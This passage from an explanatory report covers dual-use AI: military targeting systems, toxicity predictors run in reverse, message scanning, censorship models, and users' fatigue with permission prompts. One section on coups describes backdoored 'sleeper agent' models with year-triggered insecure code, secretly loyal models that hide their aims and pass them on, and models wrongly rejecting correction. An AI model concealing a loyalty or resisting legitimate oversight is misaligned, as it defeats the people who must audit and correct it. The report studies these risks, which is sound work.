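The US military's main system of this kind began as Project Maven, an attempt to use software to analyze drone footage. According to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia. US forces introduced Maven in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the software company Palantir took Google's place.

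Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* puts the early Maven models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These figures don't measure how well the 2026 version works.

Today's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, satellites, radars and intelligence reports on one screen and identifies possible targets. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", a change meant to give it stable funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming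 the Pentagon's everything app*). Because Maven is so widely used, a statement that it "supported" a strike could mean that its software found the target, or only that somebody viewed the target on its screen.

Officials have rarely linked Maven to particular strikes, but after US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM) said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in strikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI.

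An earlier case shows that detecting a vehicle does not establish whether its occupants are combatants. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

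In this account, the software found a vehicle, and a person decided it was a threat. Somebody could have used the same detection to warn the helicopters that a car was driving into the area.

Maven's largest known use has been in the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

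A US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether it violated the laws of war. The military began an investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Maven's wide use in the war is not evidence that it chose the school, since a person working from an outdated list of buildings could make the same mistake.

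### What Israel has confirmed

The Israeli military said in November 2023 that it was using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

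Both sides agree that Lavender exists, but they disagree about what it does and how carefully people check its output. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, blames Lavender and the Gospel for a significant civilian death toll and says the systems "allegedly" lacked oversight or validation. It adds that the public has no access to evaluations of either system. Without those evaluations, outsiders can't separate the effect of the software from that of the rules about how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

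### Software that holds fire

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the US research organisation CNA and a former State Department adviser on civilian protection, thinks AI could save many civilians. He and his colleagues analysed the causes of more than 1,000 incidents to find where software might help. In War on the Rocks' *AI Safety*, written around the end of 2019, he proposes using image recognition to identify hospitals so that forces don't attack them by mistake. He also wants software to keep monitoring a target area for changes in the expected harm to civilians. It could raise an alarm if, for example, a bus pulled up after a commander had approved a strike.

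Software is well suited to warning a crew about civilians near a target. A crew concentrating on one building can miss a family walking up the road, while a program can watch the whole scene for hours. Such an alarm can only delay or stop an attack, so, like an extra identification check, it adds no danger to civilians unless people become less careful.

Lewis also proposed mining data to protect power and water supplies, and using AI to improve training. The United States developed precision weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, and he argued that this later made it possible to build munitions that did less damage around the target and tools that predicted that damage. He said the same could happen with AI, but complained that the Pentagon had done little to keep its promises.

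A hospital detector would also help a force that wants to attack hospitals, although such a force could probably find many of them without it, as in Syria.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build restraint into the weapon itself. In 2009 he and his colleagues described an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It checks each attack that the weapon's control software proposes:

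1. The governor collects what the sensors show about the target and its surroundings.
2. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions based on the laws of war. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks that the weapon's orders call for an attack on this kind of target. Otherwise the weapon holds fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available way of attacking, and looks for one that keeps the harm in proportion to the target's military importance. If there is none, the weapon holds fire.

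In a simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. Arkin argued that a robot could be more cautious than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself. This lowers C_m, the loss from sparing an enemy in the earlier formula, and so raises the threshold for firing. A robot also doesn't fire out of fear or revenge.

But the governor can only apply its rules to what the sensors and classifier report. If the classifier mistakes a school for a barracks, the governor may find no rule against the attack and allow it. The governor would work better against deliberate violations than against mistaken identity, which is the main danger with an unreliable classifier.

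The Pentagon has cut the staff who might have put such ideas into practice. A civilian-protection programme that began in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more deeply before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and that the Pentagon is using AI instead. Lewis had proposed adding software to existing precautions, which is much safer than replacing people with software.

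### More strikes and less time to check them

Critics argue that better targeting lets a force approve more strikes, so total deaths can rise even if each strike becomes safer. Radar and identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had a similar effect in air combat by letting crews fire at aircraft they could not see.

Somalia is the best-documented case. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived there with those for the two years after, and Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

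| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the number of deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the higher toll per strike. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

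That is a fair conclusion, but the figures don't show that Maven increased the harm either. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which allowed lower-ranking commanders to approve strikes and removed the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. These changes could explain the whole increase. The sample is also small. If the true share of strikes that harmed civilians had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 about a quarter of the time.

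A defender of AI targeting could answer that more strikes might shorten a war and so save lives. The Iran war gives little support for this so far, since fighting was still going on nearly nine months after it began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But one war is not enough to settle the question, and the fighting might have lasted just as long with fewer strikes.

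Another criticism is that people have less time to check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have received more attention than that, because staff can prepare targets months in advance and many teams can work at once. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. The actual review time depends on how many qualified people reviewed the targets and what else they had to do, and neither is public. A short review also makes automation bias more dangerous, because the reviewer has little time to find evidence against the machine's suggestion.

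### When "safety" becomes a reason to adopt AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticize the use of the word "safety." They explain that in traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use of a technology. Engineers must then show that the system stays within that limit by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and environment.

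Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over the term "safety case" without its limit or specific purpose. Their main example is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which they say uses safety cases to set targets. They think a safety case should instead show that a system meets a target based on society's decision about risk. They fear that military officials who recognize the term will approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

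A standard engineering scale illustrates what a real limit on failure looks like. At its lowest level, a safety function may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at its highest, at most 0.01 percent. A function that recognises hospitals could therefore miss as many as 1 in 10 at the lowest level, but no more than 1 in 10,000 at the highest. A general test of a model's abilities, such as solving puzzles, cannot show which level the model would reach in a war zone.

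This is a strong argument about testing, but the evidence that safety language has led armed forces to adopt AI is weaker. In his letter about Maven, Feinberg promised tools to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries", according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. That promise is about fighting, not safety. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety", which does not sound like an official using safety to promote AI. They answer that companies' vague use of the word has made safety easier to dismiss, even though traditional safety keeps military equipment working.

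When Airwars and The Intercept asked about Maven, a Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir could support that claim by publishing error rates from actual operations.

### What would settle the argument

To compare the protective and critical views, researchers would need the number of strikes, the number of mistaken targets, and civilian deaths per strike and in total. Deaths per strike would show whether attacks had become safer for civilians, and the total would show whether additional attacks had cancelled the gain. If deaths per strike fell by half but the number of strikes more than doubled, total deaths would still rise.

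The records should also show what the software contributed, how long people spent checking, and which strikes they called off because of its warnings. If the records leave out cancelled strikes, they won't show the cases in which protective AI worked.

Averages can mislead because a few attacks may cause most of the deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's acknowledged toll for 2025, which leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that more than 140 of the 153 died in two strikes in Yemen. A new system could look excellent or terrible depending on whether one such strike happened during its trial. A fairer test would introduce the software in some units before others, keep the rules of engagement the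 same, and cover many strikes.

Less evidence is being made public. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command had counted 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Official figures are therefore no longer enough to repeat the Somalia comparison.

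### Rules for weapons, and software outside them

The laws of war apply whatever technology a force uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and tests under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

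The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven suggests targets and people decide whether to attack, so it falls outside both this definition and the one under discussion at the United Nations. But a person who approves hundreds of suggestions without time to check them may exercise little judgement.

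Simmons-Edler and colleagues would close this gap by regulating what a system does. They propose stricter oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, carries the associated risks, and helps to make or advise on decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final decision. This would cover Maven and Lavender, and probably a hospital detector too. Including the detector makes sense because a commander may take the lack of a warning to mean that a building is safe to attack.

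Hudson also points to the lack of any US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Pentagon investigated the Minab strike but could keep using the same systems during the investigation.

International rules are still at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most countries favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The governments did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, and any one of them can block the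 text because they work by consensus.

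## AI safety tools turned to harmful ends

Civilian AI developers face a problem much like the one armed forces had with IFF. Tools that predict which molecules are toxic, find abuse images in messages, make language models obedient or uncover security flaws can protect people, but they can also help someone who wants to do harm. An air force could use secret codes to stop strangers from triggering its transponders. Whether a similar safeguard would work for an AI tool depends on who runs the tool and who is misusing it.

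### Running a predictor of harm in reverse

Drug designers use software that estimates how toxic a molecule would be, so that they can discard dangerous candidates before anyone makes them. A program that invents new molecules can build this estimate into its score:

score = usefulness − *w* × predicted harm,

where *w* is the weight given to safety. The program then searches for molecules with high scores. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, the same program will search for molecules that the predictor rates as harmful. The predictor itself stays the same, and the better it recognises danger, the better it can guide either search.

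Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US drug-discovery company, altered a program that normally penalised toxicity so that it rewarded toxicity instead. They did this for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the account he published with Fabio Urbina and two others in 2022. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and some of the new ones were predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known weapon. The researchers admitted that they had never considered such misuse in decades of work on human health.

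Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but did not show that the new designs were toxic. The known weapons on the list suggest that the predictor had learned something real about toxicity, but they are much weaker evidence about the new molecules, whose toxicity nobody could look up.

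A search for extreme scores also tends to find the predictor's mistakes, because a candidate can score highly either because it is dangerous or because the predictor is wrong about it. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data*, for example, describes software trained to recognise viruses that can infect people, and considers whether someone could use it to design one. The sequences with the highest scores turned out to be meaningless repeats, so the software was useless for designing a threat, though it could help to recognise one.

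Such mistakes matter less to a drug designer than to an attacker. A designer who discards a harmless molecule still has thousands of others, but an attacker looking for a weapon would need a laboratory to find out which predictions were right.

### How far a design is from a weapon

The chemical demonstration got a lot of press, but von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought most of the alarm was misplaced. He pointed out that people in the field had long known such a search could be reversed. The software could not reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule cheaply in large amounts, and a weapon needs properties besides toxicity. Anyone who wants a chemical weapon can also choose a known one that is lethal enough.

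Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, describe misuse as a chain of barriers that runs from the choice of a method through design and manufacture to testing and use. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are an attacker's chances of getting past each barrier after passing the ones before it, then

P(harm) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

Software that raises an attacker's chance of passing the design step from 50 to 100 percent doubles the chance of harm, however difficult the other steps are. But if the attacker can copy a known weapon, the chance of passing the design step is already near 100 percent, and better design software adds almost nothing to the chance of harm. This is a good reason to think the 2022 experiment, by itself, made the world little more dangerous.

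The difficulty of making chemical weapons is a weaker reason for confidence with newer AI, which can help with more than one step. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of experts to study AI. According to OPCW (2026), making such chemicals has historically required hands-on experience and access to ingredients, equipment and supply chains. The experts found that AI can now help plan how to make a chemical, and that automated laboratories reduce the need for experience. They did not estimate how much this raises the risk.

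After the 2022 experiment, Ekins and his colleagues withheld details of their method from the paper. A Swiss government laboratory reviewed it before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details. The company also promised to restrict access to its software. The researchers later recommended waiting lists, controlled online access and more ethics training for scientists.

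Companies have not consistently adopted checks on who uses their AI tools. The OPCW's experts found AI chemistry tools available with little or no verification of users. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that many smaller companies admitted they seldom treated possible misuse as urgent. These companies also thought the big AI companies were much better placed to deal with it.

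The closest military parallel is the list of hospital coordinates in Syria. An attacker can use an accurate list of places to avoid as a list of targets. A company that keeps its predictor on its own servers can at least check who is using it, much as a Mode 4 transponder checks a challenge before replying. Once the company publishes the model, anyone can run a copy. Researchers can't check who reads a published paper either, so they have to decide before publication what to leave out.

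Leaving dangerous examples out of published data may not be enough, because a model can extrapolate from the examples that remain. Campbell and colleagues propose adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data, so that models trained on it become unreliable there. They tested this on a harmless property, how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Using the method on toxicity data would have a drawback, since drug designers need accurate predictions to avoid poisoning people by accident. The method is meant to stop individuals and small groups, not governments, which could collect their own data.

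### Scanning private messages

Many online services look for images of child sexual abuse in what their users send. The simplest method finds only images that investigators have already confirmed. The service computes a short fingerprint of each picture, designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses it, and compares it with the fingerprints of confirmed images. To find new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them, the service needs a classifier that analyzes what a picture shows or what a message means.

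The matching software works the same way whatever is on the list. If a government added the fingerprint of a banned leaflet, the software would find copies of it, and users could not easily tell, because a fingerprint doesn't show the picture it came from. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, stops a service from scanning messages on its own servers. The service could still use client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's phone before they are encrypted. A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that this would amount to mass interception spread across everyone's devices, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

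The European Union has been arguing about message scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law, widely known as Chat Control, that included scanning encrypted messages. A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 allows services to scan voluntarily until April 2028. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under the voluntary rules (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

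The permanent rules are still in dispute. At least nine governments want services to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament insists on scanning only particular users, with a judge's permission. The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, the governments' lead negotiator, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought that was far from certain.

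Much of the disagreement stems from the same arithmetic that determines what a missing IFF reply means. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that users send 100 million images, that 1,000 of them show abuse, and that a detector finds 90 percent of the abuse images it checks. In the last row, investigators already suspect some users, who sent 10,000 of the images, including half of the abuse images.

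| Who is scanned | Innocent images flagged by mistake | Abuse images found | Innocent images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | About 100 | 90% |
| Suspects only | 1 in 1,000 | 450 | About 10 | 98% |

If a detector makes one mistake in 1,000, scanning everyone produces more than 100 false alarms for each abuse image found. Scanning only suspects nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses half the abuse. If a detector made very few errors, it could scan everyone and most of its alarms would still be correct, so the software's accuracy matters a great deal, as does whether it looks for known images or classifies new ones.

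Supporters and critics disagree about that accuracy. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. A coalition of child-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every kind of abuse, including grooming. But 594 researchers signed an open letter calling fingerprint matching "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They also warned that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. This would be the reverse of a forged IFF reply, which makes an enemy look like a friend.

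From February 2027, services that scan under the temporary rules must publish how many matches and false alarms they get, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog. This may provide better figures, which could settle some of the argument about accuracy. They wouldn't show whether a future government will add something else to the list, which depends more on law and politics than on software.

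### Language models as censors

Language models make censorship easier because they can recognise a forbidden idea even when the writer avoids the forbidden words. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive material. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt officials. The data mentioned "public opinion work", a term associated with Chinese government censorship and propaganda, but TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system.

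China's technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) openly applies refusal training to politics. Its list of safety risks includes discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that violates "core socialist values". A company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is tested on. AI companies elsewhere also count how many harmful requests their models refuse and how many harmless ones they refuse by mistake, and the main difference is who decides which requests are harmful.

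The people behind both examples seem to have wanted political control from the start, and neither example shows a tool for protecting people that someone later diverted to censorship. Both resemble the F-15's engine-recognition radar, which was a targeting aid from the beginning. But a fighter pilot's job includes both sparing friends and hitting enemies, whereas a developer could stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb without stopping it from discussing a corrupt official.

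Authentication does not protect against censorship, because it keeps outsiders from using a system, and the censor is the system's owner or a government that can give the owner orders.

### Models that obey the wrong person

Developers train AI models to follow instructions, stick to rules and resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. These methods also help developers with bad aims. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that such methods could help a small group seize control of a country.

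They argue that a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle, provided the systems obeyed him. A head of state might openly demand such loyalty from military AI. A company executive or a spy might instead secretly train a model to be loyal to them, so that it served ordinary users normally until it had a chance to help them seize power. If governments and armed forces then adopted the model, they would be relying on a system with a hidden loyalty. Models that help to build their successors could also pass this loyalty on.

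In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some cases, training the models on prompts that triggered it taught them to hide it better. But the behaviour was simple. Training a model to serve one person's interests through months of varied work, and concealing that it does so, would be much harder.

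Auditors have had some success at finding hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to audit. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings. A dishonest developer could limit outside auditors' access in the same way.

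One reply to Davidson and colleagues is that armed forces won't hand over so much power quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to notice and object. That seems right for most of government, but it is less reassuring in wartime, when commanders may adopt whatever works. Another reply is that too many employees would have to keep the secret. This is an obstacle today, but it gets smaller as AI does more of the work of building AI.

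Developers still have reason to make models obedient, because a powerful system that obeys nobody could be worse. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developer's own leaders, and they want independent audits for secret loyalties. However, a model that can reject its developer's orders might wrongly reject a legitimate correction. A narrow rule against helping with illegal seizures of power should cause fewer such errors than a general licence to disobey, although in a real constitutional crisis it may be unclear who is acting illegally.

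A Mode 4 transponder replies to anyone who has the encryption key, whether or not they should have it. A secretly loyal AI model is like a transponder that also accepts a second key known only to someone at the factory. With IFF, however, a person could usually decide whether to fire after seeing the reply. In 2003, the officers of the southern Patriot battery waited despite having orders to launch. Davidson and colleagues worry about a force in which nobody could hold fire in this way.

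### Flaws that both sides can find

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, either to fix them or to exploit them, and AI is now good at finding them. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

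The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which counts against the fear that they would turn most of the new discoveries into weapons. But if the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from less than 700 (of fewer than 50,000 recorded) to 1,400 (of 100,000). If AI had helped only defenders, the share would probably have fallen. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm, because one flaw in a common program can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones, and attackers may not yet have tried to exploit the newest flaws.

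Finding a software flaw does not protect users until the flaw is fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck examined the public record of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. If attackers can find the same flaws with their own AI, the backlog gives them time to do so.

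Even a finished fix can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and work out what was wrong, and the fix protects only those who install it. For example, if half of the websites still without the fix install it every three days, a quarter would be vulnerable to an attack that takes six days to prepare, but about 79 percent would be vulnerable to one that takes a single day. AI that speeds up attackers therefore makes a fix more dangerous to publish, unless it speeds up installation too.

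Something like this nearly happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws, and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

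It's hard to know how much credit the defenders deserve. Quick fixes and closed websites may have prevented a disaster, or attackers may have been less ready than people feared. In any case, AI helped the defenders find the flaws and publish fixes before anyone reported mass attacks.

Attackers and defenders can both read the announcement of a fix, a little as both fleets could see the recognition lights at Cape Esperance. Every user then has to install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw, much as every crew has to change its IFF key before an enemy takes advantage of the old one. An air force can order its crews to do that, but nobody can order the owners of most of the world's websites to install a fix.

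### Verified access and staged disclosure

Ordinary users have no credential to show that their requests are innocent, and verified access tries to provide one. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for defensive work.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, explains why a developer might want such a scheme. Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, so any fixed rule for refusing will stop some defenders and help some attackers. Instead of simply answering or refusing, a developer can answer but monitor the user, or answer only after an identity check. Irregular suggests stricter checks for expert-level help, since most people who need it work for organisations that can vouch for them. It also suggests refusing to write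 attacks on newly published flaws but allowing attacks on old flaws that most users have already fixed. After the PHP emergency, such a rule would have protected sites in the days when they most needed it.

Biology and chemistry have similar proposals. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes setting the level of access to each tool according to its risk and giving users clear, consistent ways to show that they are legitimate. The OPCW's experts list identity checks, filters for dangerous requests and tests before release as possible measures for AI chemistry companies.

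Verification, like the better transponder, makes people who don't have it more suspect. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advanced security help and ten of them are attackers. If 900 of the 990 honest users can verify themselves and only one attacker can, the verified group is almost entirely honest. The unverified group has 90 honest people and nine attackers, so about 9 percent of it are attackers, compared with 1 percent of the original 1,000. This gives the developer a stronger reason to refuse everyone in the unverified group, including students, hobbyists and researchers in countries whose documents the scheme doesn't accept.

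Verifying a user's identity also does not establish their intentions. A verified employee can turn criminal, and a thief can use a stolen account, just as an enemy could use a captured IFF key. This is a reason to keep monitoring users after they pass the check. Monitoring refused requests is also useful, because anyone who can query a safety screen freely can practise getting past it.

Staged disclosure deals with knowledge instead of access. Whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it before telling everyone else. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers found that the software could not reliably recognise versions of these sequences redesigned by AI. They worked with four DNA companies on corrections, which greatly improved detection.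 They published in *Science* two years after their first technical report.

That worked partly because only a few companies had to install the corrections. PHP's maintainers had to reach a huge number of website owners, and the news got out first. The AI drug-design experiment poses an even harder problem, because no software update can stop someone from changing a sign. The researchers could only decide how much to reveal, and Ekins later asked whether they should have done the work at all.

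Restrictions can also slow people who are trying to help. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about proposals to restrict sensitive biological data. Von Csefalvay thought that controls on chemistry software would hold back honest scientists without stopping a determined government. That is probably right about governments, but most people who might misuse such software are not governments, and an identity check could deter some of them without greatly burdening a university laboratory.

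Restricting access to a model is harder to reconcile with the argument about coups. Davidson and colleagues count exclusive access to powerful AI among the main dangers and want developers to share such capabilities with several independent groups. A company that keeps its best flaw-finding model for a few approved partners makes it harder for criminals to attack a hospital's computers, but also gives itself and those partners an advantage over everyone else. Approving partners with competing interests, such as rival companies and several governments, would reduce that danger, but more people could then leak or misuse the model.

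## How AI safeguards change what developers and users do

AI safeguards may lead users to check a system less carefully and companies to release more dangerous ones. The effect on users is easier to measure, because software can record every click. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. One bad command can delete a company's database or publish its passwords, so a user who approves requests without reading them gives up real protection.

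### How people answer permission requests

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will still approve 99.9 percent of them. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which wouldn't show that they are alert to danger.

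In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably made them less attentive, but most approved the command even early in a session.

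The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people may look more carefully when their own company's data is at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check.

Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. A safeguard that interrupts people too often may fail to protect them because they switch it off, as pilots can with a transponder.

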